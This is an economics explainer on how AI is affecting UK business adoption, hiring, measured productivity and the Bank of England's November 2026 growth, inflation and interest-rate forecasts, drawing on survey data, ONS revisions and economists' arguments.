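The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, published on 29 October 2026, describes the same shallow use in financial terms. The Institute, a UK research organisation, reviewed studies from around the world and interviewed experts in business, academia and government. It uses the term "AI ambition gap" for the shortfall between the benefits a business could get from AI and those it does get.

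The researchers say this is because the gains shrink at each step from a single task to a whole job, a team, a company and finally the economy. For example, developers with AI coding tools write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. To get more out of the tools, companies would have to reorganise testing as well as coding. Only one organisation in four has changed how it works to make the most of AI, and fewer than half have got beyond pilot projects.

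The Institute also reports that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere, while only 6% of firms get 5% or more of their profits from it. Both figures come from an international review, and the 89% is far above any of the UK rates for firms. Comparing how many firms use AI with how many profit from it is also weaker evidence for the headline than comparing what firms spend with what they earn. Bytes Technology Group, the UK technology company that commissioned the work, has a commercial interest in persuading businesses to close the gap.

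The finding still fits what British firms say about themselves. It doesn't contradict Bailey's claim, which was about spending on AI, not returns.

### Few jobs lost, fewer vacancies filled

The Bank of England says in its November Monetary Policy Report that Decision Maker Panel firms, taken together, report close to zero effect of AI on employment so far. Nine in ten executives in the four-country survey reported no effect on jobs at their own firm.

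The ONS results are similar. Among firms using AI to improve operations, 63% said it had not changed their headcount, 6% said it had reduced it and 1% said it had increased it. The rest did not know or thought the question did not apply. Given the shares of firms that use AI and that use it for operations, the 6% figure suggests that only a little over 1% of firms with ten or more staff have cut jobs because of AI. In the British Chambers of Commerce survey, 95% of the small and mid-sized firms using AI said it had not affected the size of their workforce over the past year.

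Contacts of the Bank's Agents say AI is making firms less likely to hire, or to replace people who leave, but not materially more likely to fire anyone. These surveys could easily miss that effect.

Suppose a firm has 100 staff and 15 leave in a normal year. If it replaces 12 of them, its workforce shrinks by 3% without any redundancies. If it replaces 14, its workforce shrinks by only 1%, which its finance director may not mention in a survey, but it hires about 7% fewer people than usual. An effect too small to notice in employment can therefore matter a good deal to people looking for work.

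The panel's "close to zero" figure is also an average, so a consultancy recruiting people to install AI can offset an insurer letting its claims department shrink.

Executives in the four countries did expect AI to cut employment at their firms, by an average of 0.7% over the following three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5%. With the same turnover of 15 people per 100 staff, a 0.7% cut spread over three years would reduce annual hiring by less than 2%. But executives made those forecasts by March 2026 at the latest, and the AI models that firms can buy have improved a good deal since.

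AI may be changing jobs more than it is removing them. More than half of the firms that create visual content with AI said it had affected creative or design roles. Among firms using machine learning to process data, 41% said it had affected administrative or clerical roles. About 40% of medium-sized and large businesses were training existing staff in AI skills, while about 10% of businesses said they were automating or replacing roles.

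### Lombardelli on a jobs market "stuck in low gear"

Clare Lombardelli, a Deputy Governor of the Bank and a member of the MPC, gave a speech on low hiring that the press reported the day after Bailey's lecture. Norman (2026), in *Bank of England warns youth jobs crisis risks leaving 'lasting scars'*, quoted her as saying that the jobs market was "stuck in low gear". According to EconoTimes' *UK labour market slowdown limits hiring and worker mobility* (2026), she argued that the market was cooling mainly because firms were hiring less, which made it harder to enter work or change jobs.

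Financial News' *Lombardelli says UK jobs market is cooling through weak hiring, not firing* (2026) reports that young people account for about 40% of UK unemployment, which is far more than their share of the workforce. Lombardelli said that headline employment figures hide young people's difficulties, according to Popowicz's *BoE deputy signals more hikes in 'low-hire, low-fire' dynamic* (2026).

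The Bank reports better headline figures, with employment up 0.3% in the three months to August and unemployment down to 4.7%, although these figures are volatile and few people answer the survey behind them. Redundancies have shown little sign of rising, which is reassuring for people who already have jobs. Any hiring slowdown, whatever its cause, hurts school leavers and graduates most because they still need to be hired.

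### AI, labour costs or weak demand?

The Agents' reports about AI would lead us to expect the pattern Lombardelli described, with little hiring and little firing. But high labour costs and weak demand can also produce it, and they fit the timing better.

The Bank says firms have been hiring fewer people since early 2024. A few months before that, only about 12% of firms with ten or more staff used any AI. Adoption then rose quickly, but hiring stabilised in 2026, and recruiters reported stronger hiring in August and September. If AI were the main cause of the decline, hiring should have kept getting worse as adoption rose.

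The slowdown has also affected many industries, whatever their exposure to AI. Employment growth has fallen in shops, hotels and restaurants, which have many low-paid jobs and relatively little work that a language model can do.

Labour costs are a better explanation there. In April 2025, the government raised employers' national insurance from 13.8% to 15% and lowered the salary at which firms start paying it from £9,100 to £5,000. This added about £750 a year to the cost of employing someone on £20,000, or 3.7% of their pay, and about £1,230, or 2%, for someone on £60,000. The minimum wage was also rising. In February 2026, the Agents reported that more firms than expected had cut headcount in response to the two changes. The labour market has steadied this year as both pressures eased. Young people do many of the jobs that became more expensive, so these costs may explain much of their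 difficulty too.

Labour hoarding affected hiring at a wider range of firms. In 2022 and 2023, when staff were hard to find, many companies kept more people than they needed because they expected demand to pick up. Since then, they have been able to meet new orders with existing staff. Weak demand made this easier in late 2025, when the economy barely grew, but weak demand is a less convincing explanation for low hiring in 2026.

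AI's part in the slowdown is therefore probably small overall, and the Bank cites several studies that found no clear effect on total employment. The effect could be larger for particular groups, such as graduates. If a law firm needs fewer trainees to read documents, or a software company needs fewer junior programmers, the national figures would barely change, but graduates would have fewer openings at those firms. The Agents' reports are the best UK evidence that this is happening, but they do not include the number of firms involved or the types of jobs that have gone unfilled.

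Labour hoarding can't explain low hiring for much longer. Some of the Agents' contacts say they have already cut their headcount as far as they can, and firms' remaining spare capacity is mostly in buildings and equipment. If orders keep growing and those firms still don't recruit, AI will become a more likely explanation.

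## Has AI made UK firms more productive yet?

UK firms say AI has made them a little more productive. Executives on the Decision Maker Panel put the gain at about 0.5% over the past three years, or about 0.17 percentage points a year. Output per worker has recently grown by roughly 1.5% a year, so by their estimate AI accounts for about a tenth of that growth. The Bank of England attributes much of the recent improvement to firms meeting extra demand with their existing staff, which they cannot keep doing.

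The same executives expect AI to add about five times as much each year over the next three years.

### How fast is productivity growing?

The ONS revised its productivity figures this autumn. It used to take hours worked from the Labour Force Survey, which asks a sample of people about their jobs. Fewer people now respond, and people on holiday are especially likely to miss it. When statisticians filled the gaps with a person's previous answers, they could record a normal working week for someone who was on holiday. This overstated hours worked and so made output per hour look too low. The old data even implied that people were taking less leave than the legal minimum.

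The new "component approach" takes data on jobs, workers and hours from the best source for each, and adjusts for leave and other absences. *Introducing our improved measure of productivity* (Taylor, 2026) reports that this approach puts growth in output per hour at 1.3% a year between 2009 and 2019, up from the ONS's previous estimate of 0.7%.

On 17 November, ONS's *Labour productivity, UK* (2026) extended the new figures to the third quarter of 2026. Output per hour was 2.5% higher than a year earlier, and output per worker 2.0% higher. The quarterly figures below come from McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles's *Q3 2026* (2026).

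| Growth on a year earlier | Output per hour | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Q4 2025 | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| Q1 2026 | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Q2 2026 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Q3 2026 | 2.5% | 2.0% |

About half of the latest 2.5% growth in output per hour came in a single quarter, when it jumped by 1.3%. The figure a year earlier was 4.1%, but output per worker grew by only 1.6% over the same period, so the average worker's hours must have fallen by about 2.4%, or 50 minutes in a 35-hour week. Such a big change in one year suggests that hours are still hard to measure. Growth in output per worker has been steadier and fits the Bank's own estimate of about 1.5% a year.

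There are now three official estimates of annual growth in output per hour for the second quarter of 2026. In an earlier release, ONS (2026) put it at 0.7% using payroll records and −0.2% using the Labour Force Survey. The component approach gives 1.7%. Most of the difference comes from how the ONS counts labour, and a little comes from a small revision to GDP. The highest and lowest estimates are 1.9 points apart, about 11 times the yearly gain of 0.17 points that firms attribute to AI. Nobody could find an effect that small in data like these, so the Bank has to ask firms.

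Estimates of output per worker also depend on the method. In *UK national productivity trends*, Barbas, Valero and Van Reenen (2026) found that output per worker rose by 2.8% between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026 when measured with payroll data, but by only 0.3% with the Labour Force Survey.

Mixing old and new figures could also give the false impression of an AI boom. Comparing the latest 2.5% with the old estimate of 0.7% for the 2010s would suggest that productivity growth had more than tripled since ChatGPT came out. The new method puts average growth in the 2010s at 1.3%, and growth in the three quarters before the latest one was only slightly higher than that.

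### Why output per worker has risen

The Bank of England dates the pickup in productivity to early 2024. Since then, employment growth has slowed while output has kept rising. The Bank considers three explanations: the end of labour hoarding, higher labour costs and AI.

It gives most weight to labour hoarding. Suppose a firm kept 100 staff in 2023 but had work for only 95. If its orders then rise by 5% and it hires nobody, its output per worker rises by 5%. It will need more people for the next 5%, so the improvement happens only once.

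The Bank's main evidence against AI being the main cause is that the improvement has spread evenly across industries. If AI were the main cause, productivity should be growing faster in the industries that use it most. But productivity growth varies no more between industries now than it did on average before the pandemic, and employment growth has weakened in many of them. AI could still produce this pattern if every industry had adopted it at the same speed, but information and communication firms are more than four times as likely to use it as construction firms.

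Higher labour costs can raise average productivity without making any worker more productive. A company with eight workers who each produce £60,000 a year and two lower-paid workers who each produce £30,000 has an average of £54,000. If a higher minimum wage leads the company to cut one of the lower-paid jobs, the average rises by 5% to about £56,700, but total output falls by almost 6%. The Bank thinks something like this may have happened in shops, hotels and restaurants, where productivity growth has picked up despite little exposure to AI. It is unsure how large the effect is.

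Information and communication is the obvious place to look for gains from AI. Productivity growth there has also picked up since early 2024, but it has not risen above its pre-pandemic average. This is evidence against a large effect, but weaker evidence against a small one. According to Yotzov and colleagues, UK executives in this industry estimated last winter that AI had raised their productivity by 0.8% over three years, the biggest gain they found in any industry. That is less than 0.3 percentage points a year, which would be easy to miss in an industry whose growth varies a lot. The ONS will publish industry figures calculated using the new method in February 2027, and they should allow a better test.

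The Bank estimates that AI has added 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth since early 2024, and it gives no figure for any other cause. It assumes that UK productivity normally grows by 1% a year, so recent growth of about 1.5% is half a point faster than normal. AI would account for between a fifth and two-fifths of that extra half point, but only about a tenth of total growth. The Bank concedes that the new ONS data may mean the normal rate is above 1%, which would make the pickup smaller.

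Before the new figures came out, the Productivity Institute argued that a rise in productivity is not an improvement in capability if it happens only because labour input has stopped growing. The November release partly fits that description. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles report that output rose by 2.0% over the year while hours worked fell by 0.5%, so a fifth of the growth in output per hour came from the fall in hours.

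### Where the 0.5% comes from

The Bank runs the Decision Maker Panel, a monthly online survey of firms with ten or more staff. A team at the University of Nottingham phones companies, checks that it has reached a senior executive, and invites that person to join. Respondents are not paid, and more than 90% of them are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers.

The slides that Yotzov and colleagues presented in June give the wording of the question. It asks how adopting AI has affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years. Executives choose one of five answers, and the researchers turn each into a number:

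- a rise of more than 5% counts as +7.5%
- a smaller rise counts as +2.5%
- no effect counts as zero
- a smaller fall counts as −2.5%
- a fall of more than 5% counts as −7.5%

They then average the answers, giving firms with more employees more weight. About 2,000 UK firms took part between November 2025 and January 2026, and 89% of them reported no effect. The average gain was between 0.2% and 0.3%. Suppose, for example, that 9% of firms reported a small rise, 1% a large rise and 1% a small fall. The sum would be:

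(9% × 2.5) + (1% × 7.5) − (1% × 2.5) = 0.275%

The result depends heavily on the values the researchers chose. If the firms with small changes moved by 1% rather than 2.5%, the average in this example would drop to about 0.16%. If instead the 1% of firms with large gains had improved by 20%, the average would rise to 0.4%.

These UK firms are also part of the four-country survey of executives published in February. Fortune (2026) reported that nearly 90% of firms had seen no impact from AI, and related the finding to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In the first version of the paper, "over 80%" of firms reported no effect on employment or productivity. In the March revision, which is the source of the UK's 89%, the share reporting no effect on productivity across all four countries is also 89%.

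The four-country survey neither contradicts the Bank's 0.5% nor provides independent evidence for it. An average gain of 0.29% across the four countries is compatible with nine firms in ten seeing no gain. It means the remaining firms gained an average of a little over 2.5%.

The UK figure has risen since the winter. The researchers planned another round of the survey for May to July 2026, which is probably the source of the 0.5% the Bank published in November. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarises a revised version of the four-country paper, in which executives put AI's contribution at 0.2 points a year over the past three years, close to the UK's 0.17 points.

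If the 0.5% comes from the summer round, the reported gain roughly doubled in about six months, rising by a quarter of a percentage point. Taken literally, that is a pace of half a point a year, three times the three-year average. Two survey averages based on rough answer bands are weak evidence for such a precise claim, but the direction is plausible because adoption was rising and the AI models available to firms were improving.

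### Can executives tell?

Panel members' answers on sales and employment closely match their company accounts, and their forecasts for the year ahead have been fairly accurate. But their answers about AI's effect are judgements, because company accounts don't show what sales would have been without AI.

An executive who approved an expensive AI project has a reason to think it worked. But most panel members use AI little themselves and may not know how much time their staff save with free chatbots. Staff may also spend some of that time on longer breaks or on improving their work in ways that don't raise sales.

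Sales per employee is also a loose measure of productivity. If an insurer with 100 staff closes a ten-person claims team and pays an AI company to do the work, its sales per employee rise by 11%, though much of the saving may go to the supplier. To measure productivity properly, the researchers would have to subtract what the insurer now pays for the service from its sales.

The panel excludes firms with fewer than ten staff. Among firms that use AI, these are the most likely to use it extensively, so the survey may miss some large gains. But firms this small employ too few people to change the national figure much.

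### What firms expect over the next three years

UK executives report that AI raised annual productivity growth by 0.17 percentage points over the past three years, and they expect it to add about 0.9 points a year over the next three, according to the Bank of England. The increase of about 0.7 points a year would leave output per worker about 2.2% higher after three years than if AI had kept contributing at its recent rate. It would also raise productivity growth from the 1% that the Bank considers normal to about 1.7%.

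Executives expect roughly half of the 0.9 points to come from faster output growth and half from slower employment growth. If the people these firms don't hire find equally productive work elsewhere, GDP could gain almost the full 0.9 points a year. If they stay out of work, it gains only about 0.45.

UK expectations have risen each time the panel has reported them.

| UK executives' estimates | Gain over past three years | Gain expected over next three | Expected effect on employment |
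|---|---|---|---|
| February–April 2025 | – | 1.5% | −0.8% |
| November 2025–January 2026 | 0.2–0.3% | 1.9% | −1.4% |
| Bank's November 2026 report | 0.5% | about 2.7% | about −1.4% |

The last row converts the Bank's yearly figure into a three-year total and splits it in half. Productivity is output divided by employment, so last winter's answers implied that AI would raise output by about 0.5%, while the latest imply about 1.4%. Executives have become more hopeful about how much AI will help them produce and sell, but they still expect much the same effect on jobs.

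*Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) found that larger US companies expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones expected modest increases.

In the earliest UK forecast, from early 2025, executives expected a gain of 1.5% over three years. At an even pace, that would have been about 0.6% by the summer of 2026, on top of anything AI had already achieved. That summer, executives reported a gain of 0.5% over the previous three years. This rough comparison suggests they were somewhat too optimistic about the first 15 months or so, but they may have expected most of the gain to come later.

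Economists disagree far more than executives do. Yotzov and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise US productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years with Joseph Briggs and Devesh Kodnani's forecast of 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. Acemoglu's figure is for total factor productivity, which excludes gains from giving workers more equipment, so the two are not strictly comparable. Even so, UK firms think AI has already raised their productivity by most of the 0.66% that Acemoglu estimates as the ten-year upper limit for the United States.

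### Why the gains may come late

Electricity raised productivity slowly, partly because few owners wanted to knock down a profitable steam-powered mill. Layouts designed for electric motors therefore spread largely as companies opened new plants. Around 1990, the economic historian Paul David used this history to explain why computers had done so little for productivity.

An insurer that uses AI may need to reconsider who approves a claim, which records the software can read and who is responsible for its mistakes. Until it does, a claims letter that AI writes in seconds may still wait two days for a signature.

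Reorganisation also distorts the statistics. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the pattern the productivity J-curve. When firms adopt a technology like AI, they spend a lot of time redesigning procedures and training people. This work is an investment, because it pays off for years, but national accounts mostly leave it out. Measured productivity therefore looks too low at first and too high later:

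measured productivity = (total output − unrecorded investment) ÷ hours worked

A hypothetical company has 100 staff who produce £10 million of services a year. In the first year, five of them stop serving customers to work on new procedures, so sales drop to £9.5 million. Official productivity falls by 5%, even though the company has also produced new procedures worth about £500,000. In the third year, all 100 staff are serving customers again and the new procedures lift sales to £10.6 million. Official productivity is now almost 12% higher than in the first year, although the true improvement is 6%.

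The distortion lowers measured productivity *growth* only while this hidden investment is rising. If firms spend the same share of their time on reorganisation every year, the level of measured productivity is lower but its growth rate doesn't change.

The J-curve could hide another 0.5% of productivity in Britain only if unrecorded AI investment had grown from almost nothing to about 0.5% of GDP, or £15 billion a year. That is possible but looks high, because few firms say they have trained most of their staff to use AI, and most still report only light use. Most software spending doesn't count towards the £15 billion, because statisticians already record it as investment. Unrecorded investment probably hides some of the gain, but the simpler main explanation for the small effect is that many firms have not changed much yet.

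The J-curve could also be used to excuse any disappointing number. But the curve predicts that measured gains should rise as firms finish reorganising, which the statistics can eventually test. The panel's estimate rose this year, as predicted, but it could also have risen simply because more firms were using AI.

### Frey and the "verification tax"

The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects the gains to stay modest even after firms have had time to adapt. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that AI differs from earlier digital tools in a way that limits the time it can save.

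Computers sped up calculation and the search for information. A spreadsheet might contain bad data, but it did its sums correctly, and a document found online was the same as the one in the library. AI produces the finished work itself, such as a legal argument or a piece of code, and can get it wrong in ways that look convincing. Someone who understands the subject therefore has to check it. Frey calls this cost the verification tax:

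net gain = time saved producing a draft − time spent making sure it is right

In his example from April, the Wall Street law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency motion with invented citations, and the opposing lawyers noticed them.

Frey expects AI to help most where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. In a large study of customer support, an AI assistant raised productivity by about 14% on average, and by much more for new staff. In a trial with experienced software developers working on their own projects, AI tools made them about 19% slower, largely because of the time they spent writing prompts, waiting and correcting the results. Frey also thinks that AI agents will make mistakes more harmful, since an agent can move money or delete a database. If firms hire fewer juniors, they may eventually run out of people who know enough to check the agents' work.

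But firms have always checked human work too, so only the extra checking reduces the time AI saves. Suppose a trainee at a law firm takes five hours to draft a court document and a partner spends one hour checking it. If AI writes the draft in minutes and the partner needs three hours to check it, the firm saves about three hours, even though checking takes three times as long.

Frey could answer that the partner's time is scarcer. If a partner's hour costs four times as much as a trainee's, the old method costs the equivalent of nine trainee hours and the new one costs twelve, so the firm would save time but spend more. AI becomes cheaper once the partner needs less than two and a quarter hours. Frey's case therefore depends on checking staying slow, and his evidence for that is already dated, because the developers in the trial used tools from early 2025 and models have improved a great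 deal since then.

Workers' reports support a weaker version of his argument. EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains* (2026) describes a June 2026 European Central Bank survey in which about 56% of people who used AI at work said they completed more work. Those whose output had not increased mostly blamed the extra time they spent reviewing. Reviewing therefore reduces the gains, but most users still seem to get more done overall.

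National data from the United States are more favourable to Frey. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas wrote in March 2026 that a large upward revision to US figures showed signs of gains from AI. But on the measure Frey prefers, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder when business is good, productivity grew by only 0.2% over the year to the end of 2025. In October, Orrell reports, the Apollo economist Torsten Slok still found no acceleration in the AI era on a similar measure. Frey's adjustment also matters for Britain, because it removes the kind of temporary gain that the Bank says explains much of the UK's improvement.

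Frey compares AI with the computer boom, when American output per hour grew by about 3% a year. UK executives' forecasts imply British productivity growth of about 1.7%. AI's contribution could therefore increase fivefold, as the executives expect, and still not match the computer's, as Frey predicts.

### How a fifth of growth and a 0.5% gain can both be true

The Bank's two AI figures look inconsistent partly because "just under a fifth" is a share of growth, while 0.5% is a change in productivity. The gap is much smaller when both are converted into percentage points a year.

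| | AI's contribution to GDP growth | AI's effect on productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's figure | Just under a fifth | About 0.5% |
| What it covers | Extra output from three industries that supply AI | Sales per employee at firms across the economy |
| Period | Start of 2026 to the autumn | Past three years |
| In percentage points a year | About 0.45 | About 0.17 |

AI's contribution to growth is two to three times its effect on productivity. The two figures cover different periods, which explains some of the remaining gap. The productivity figure is an average that includes 2023 and 2024, when few firms used AI, so AI's effect on productivity in 2026 alone is probably above 0.17 points.

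The rest of the gap arises because selling AI can add to output sooner than using it does. Suppose a bank pays a consultancy £1 million to install an AI system, and the consultancy hires ten engineers to do the work. The consultancy's output rises by £1 million straight away, and so does GDP if the bank counts the system as an investment. But the bank's staff may not serve more customers until the following year, if ever. If the panel asks before then whether AI has raised the bank's sales per employee, the bank will say it has not.

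This explanation could hold even though the ONS found that total hours worked fell over the year to the third quarter, because AI suppliers can grow without adding to the total. Some of their engineers must have come from other employers, and some consultancies probably had people with too little to do. If a consultancy with 100 staff and work for 90 wins AI contracts that keep another nine busy, its output per worker rises by 10% without AI having done any of the work.

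The ONS would correctly record this as higher productivity, because the consultancy is producing more per worker, but the cause is that it has more orders. Some of the recent growth that the Bank attributes to the end of labour hoarding may therefore come from clients' spending on AI. That part would fade if clients stopped placing new orders, whereas a claims handler who has learned to settle twice as many claims with AI would keep doing so.

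## How does AI fit into the Bank of England's growth and inflation forecast?

The Bank of England expects growth to more than halve in 2027. Its forecast treats AI mainly as a source of extra demand and does not rely on it to make workers more productive. That demand was a small part of the case for raising Bank Rate to 4% on 5 November, because energy costs were already giving firms a reason to raise prices, which is easier when customers are spending.

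If AI raises productivity by as much as firms expect, the economy could grow faster, with lower inflation, than the Bank forecasts. The Bank regards this as a growing possibility but leaves it out of its central projection.

### The forecast to 2029

The table gives the November 2026 projection, with the July figures in brackets. July's forecast stopped at 2028.

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
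| GDP growth, fourth quarter on a year earlier | 2.2% (1.2%) | 1.0% (1.4%) | 1.4% (1.7%) | 1.6% |
| GDP growth, whole year on previous year | 1.6% (1.1%) | 1.3% (1.1%) | 1.2% (1.7%) | 1.5% |
| Unemployment, fourth quarter | 4.8% (5.1%) | 5.0% (5.3%) | 5.1% (5.2%) | 5.0% |
| Inflation, fourth quarter | 3.8% (3.2%) | 4.0% (2.1%) | 2.0% (1.9%) | 1.8% |
| Slack, fourth quarter, as a share of potential output | 1.0% (1.3%) | 1.2% (0.9%) | 1.3% (0.7%) | 1.1% |
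| Bank Rate assumed, fourth quarter | 3.9% (3.9%) | 4.9% (4.2%) | 4.9% (4.1%) | 4.7% |

The Bank of England has cut its forecast for growth during 2027 from 1.4% to 1.0%, but raised its whole-year figure from 1.1% to 1.3%. The two growth rows differ because the whole-year figure compares average output in 2027 with average output in 2026, and the economy grew so much during 2026 that it will start 2027 well above that year's average. Even if GDP didn't grow at all during 2027, average output would be about 0.8% higher than in 2026, so most of the 1.3% is growth that has already happened.

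Growth in 2026 is one percentage point higher than the Bank forecast in July, but the Bank expects two weaker years to shrink the cumulative gain to about 0.3% by the end of 2028. Higher energy prices will cut households' real incomes, mortgage rates have risen, and the government is borrowing less. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster of the public finances, expects borrowing to fall from 4.2% of GDP in 2026–27 to 1.8% in 2031–32, mostly because of higher taxes.

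The biggest change in the forecast is to business investment. In July the Bank expected business investment to fall by 1.5% in 2026, but now expects it to rise by 4.3%. Since business investment is about a tenth of GDP, this revision adds almost 0.6 percentage points to forecast GDP growth before subtracting imports. AI explains only part of the change. For 2027, the Bank forecasts growth of 2.5% in business investment and only 0.5% in household spending.

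The Bank thinks the boost from AI may last longer than the other supports for growth, but it does not publish a figure for AI's contribution in 2027. If AI suppliers kept adding to output at this year's pace, they would contribute about 0.45 percentage points, or nearly half of the 1.0% growth expected during 2027. AI's share of growth could therefore more than double even if its contribution did not speed up, because growth in the rest of the economy is slowing.

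The Bank Rate row is an assumption taken from market interest rates, not the Bank's plan. Those rates include compensation for risk as well as investors' expectations. In the Bank's survey of market participants, the median expectation was for Bank Rate to reach 4.25% in February and be back at 3.5% two years from now. Inflation ends the forecast below target, which also suggests rates would not need to stay close to 4.9%.

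### From likely cuts to a rise

At the start of the year, the MPC was still discussing how quickly to cut rates. In February it voted five to four to keep Bank Rate at 3.75%, and all four dissenters wanted a cut. The Bank of England said then that further cuts were likely, and expected inflation to fall to 2.1% by the second quarter.

War in the Middle East changed that forecast. Oil cost about $66 a barrel in January and averaged $108 in October. Inflation rose from 2.6% in June to 3.5% in September, and the Bank expects it to reach about 5% in the middle of 2027. In November 2025, according to MNI's *BOE WATCH*, the Bank forecast inflation of 2.5% for the end of 2026 and 2.0% for the end of 2027. Its forecast for the end of 2027 had risen only to 2.1% by July but is now 4.0%.

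The Bank has also raised its growth forecast. In April, soon after the war began, every scenario it published had GDP growing by less than 1.2% over the year to the end of 2026. The forecast was 1.2% in July and 2.2% in November. An energy shock normally raises inflation and lowers growth, so forecasters do not often have to raise their forecasts for both at once.

Support for a rate rise grew over the summer. Bruce (2026) reported for Reuters that Megan Greene, an external member of the MPC, and Huw Pill, the Bank's chief economist, voted for 4% in June. By July three members supported it, according to the Bank of England's *Bank Rate maintained at 3.75%* (2026). In November all nine members voted for a rise. Eight backed 4% and Catherine Mann wanted 4.25%, according to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Raises Rate to 4% in 8-1 Vote* (2026). The increase was the first in more than three years.

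The Bank cannot lower oil prices, so it focuses on how a rise in them later affects inflation. *Searching for signposts*, a September 2026 lecture by MPC member Alan Taylor, separates three kinds of effect. Higher petrol and heating bills raise inflation directly. Firms raise it indirectly when they pass on some of their own energy costs. Second-round effects come from changes in behaviour, such as workers asking for bigger pay rises to make up for lost income, or firms raising prices because they expect their competitors to. A central bank can usually wait for the direct effects to pass, but second-round effects can keep inflation going after energy prices have stopped rising.

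The November data showed little sign of second-round effects, but the MPC raised rates because it thought they had become more likely, partly due to the strong economy. In July it had expected weak demand to limit these effects by making it harder for firms to raise prices and for workers to bargain for higher pay. That restraint now looks weaker. Stronger activity "is good news, but it adds to the risk" of energy costs spreading to other prices, the Bank said in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Bank of England raises benchmark interest rate to 4 pct* (2026). Danske Bank's *Bank of England* (2026) also attributes the decision to both the energy shock and the more resilient economy.

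### Why good news about AI can raise interest rates

Good news about AI can raise interest rates because, as Donald Kohn said in October, AI raises demand before it raises supply. 亓 reports that Kohn considered the resulting pressure on prices one reason the US Federal Reserve had moved towards tighter policy. The Fed raised its main interest rate by a quarter of a point in September.

An economy that could produce 100 without overheating but produces 99 has slack of 1%, close to the Bank's estimate for Britain. If firms there order AI systems from domestic consultancies and the work adds 0.3 to output, slack falls to 0.7%, because none of the systems is running yet and potential output is still 100. Consultancies offer more money to compete for engineers, who spend some of it. A restaurant near their office can then raise its prices to cover its gas bill without losing customers. The central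 bank has to keep interest rates a little higher than it otherwise would.

A few years later the systems work, so staff handle more customers in the same hours and potential output rises to 101. If spending has not changed, slack is now about 1.7%. Each sale costs less to produce, firms with spare capacity compete for customers, and the central bank can cut rates.

| | Before AI | While firms install AI | After AI raises productivity |
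|---|---|---|---|
| Potential output | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| Actual output | 99 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
| Slack | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Pressure on interest rates | – | Up | Down |

The last column assumes that nobody spends the gains. In practice, higher productivity raises wages or profits, and people spend part of the money. If demand rose by the full amount, slack would go back to 0.7%. People would be better off and inflation would be no worse, but the central bank would have no reason to cut interest rates. Spending can even rise before the gains arrive, if households or companies borrow against income they expect from AI.

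AI spending adds to growth only while it is rising, but it can keep inflation higher even after it levels off. Inflation depends on slack in the economy, which stays smaller for as long as the spending continues.

By a rough calculation, energy prices mattered several times more than AI to the Bank's November decision. A common textbook rule raises interest rates by half a percentage point when output rises by 1% relative to potential. AI added about 0.23% to GDP in the second and third quarters, when the economy was beating the Bank's July forecast. Even if the Bank expected none of that and none of it raised potential output, the rule would raise rates by little more than 0.1 points. The interest rate paths that the Bank calculates from its own policy rules have risen since July by an average of 0.6 to 0.9 points for 2027 to 2029, which the Bank attributes to energy prices and their second-round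 effects.

### How long before supply catches up?

Interest rate changes take time to affect inflation, so the MPC has to guess how soon the productivity gains will arrive. Studies of past rate changes put the largest effect on inflation anywhere from nine months to four years later, and the Bank's latest work on UK data points to about a year. November's rise will therefore have much of its effect in late 2027 or later.

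Firms on the Decision Maker Panel expect AI to add about 0.7 percentage points a year more to productivity growth than it has recently. If they are right, potential output could be 0.7% higher by the end of 2027 than if AI kept contributing at its recent pace, or about 0.35% higher if the people firms don't hire because of AI stay out of work. Even the lower figure would equal what AI has added to demand so far this year.

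If the firms' forecast is right, the period in which AI adds to demand but hardly to supply would be short. The MPC would have to act on the forecast before seeing the productivity gains, though. If it kept rates low and the gains never came, inflation would already be around 5% by the time it found out.

AI may also be restraining inflation in a way that Kohn's argument doesn't cover. Klaas Knot, the former Dutch central bank chief, said at the same Shanghai conference that European workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI was one reason pay had risen only modestly this year, 亓 reports. Workers who fear being replaced ask for less, whether or not AI could do their jobs. In Britain, regular private-sector pay was growing at 3% in August, although other measures put it closer to 4%. The Bank's Agents hear that AI is making firms less willing to recruit, which should also weaken workers' bargaining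 position. Nobody has measured the effect on UK wages, but weaker pay growth would reduce the second-round effects that the MPC raised rates to prevent.

Knot also described how AI could push up borrowing costs without any central bank acting. Companies raise money for AI on a world market, so their demand for funds can raise interest rates in other countries. He thought such spillovers explained much of the rise in Europe's long-term rates. The Bank, by contrast, attributes the rise in long-term government borrowing costs mainly to geopolitical uncertainty and worries about public debt.

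### Memory chips and import prices

AI also adds to British inflation through imports, and would do so even if no British company used it. Data centres need huge numbers of memory chips, which also go into phones, laptops and cars. When AI companies outbid other buyers for these chips, those products cost more to make.

Falling Chinese export prices used to help keep British inflation down. They fell by more than 2% in the year to the third quarter of 2025. In February, the Bank of England expected inflation in core goods, which exclude food and energy, to slow to 0.9% by June 2026. Since then, Chinese export prices have risen, and the Bank said in its November report that AI-related products were the largest factor. The Bank now thinks core goods inflation could exceed 2.5% by the second quarter of 2027.

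The Bank of England expects import prices, excluding fuel, to rise by 1.9% over 2026 and 1.5% over 2027, more than double its July forecasts of 0.8% and 0.6%. It does not separate the effect of AI on these prices from that of energy, which has raised costs for foreign manufacturers.

When import prices rise faster, domestic prices have to rise more slowly for the Bank to meet its 2% inflation target. If imports make up a quarter of what consumers buy and their prices rise by 0.8%, domestic prices can rise by 2.4% without taking overall inflation above the target. If import prices rise by 1.9% instead, domestic prices can rise by only 2.0%. The Bank would then have to hold down UK wages and profits in response to a chip shortage in Asia.

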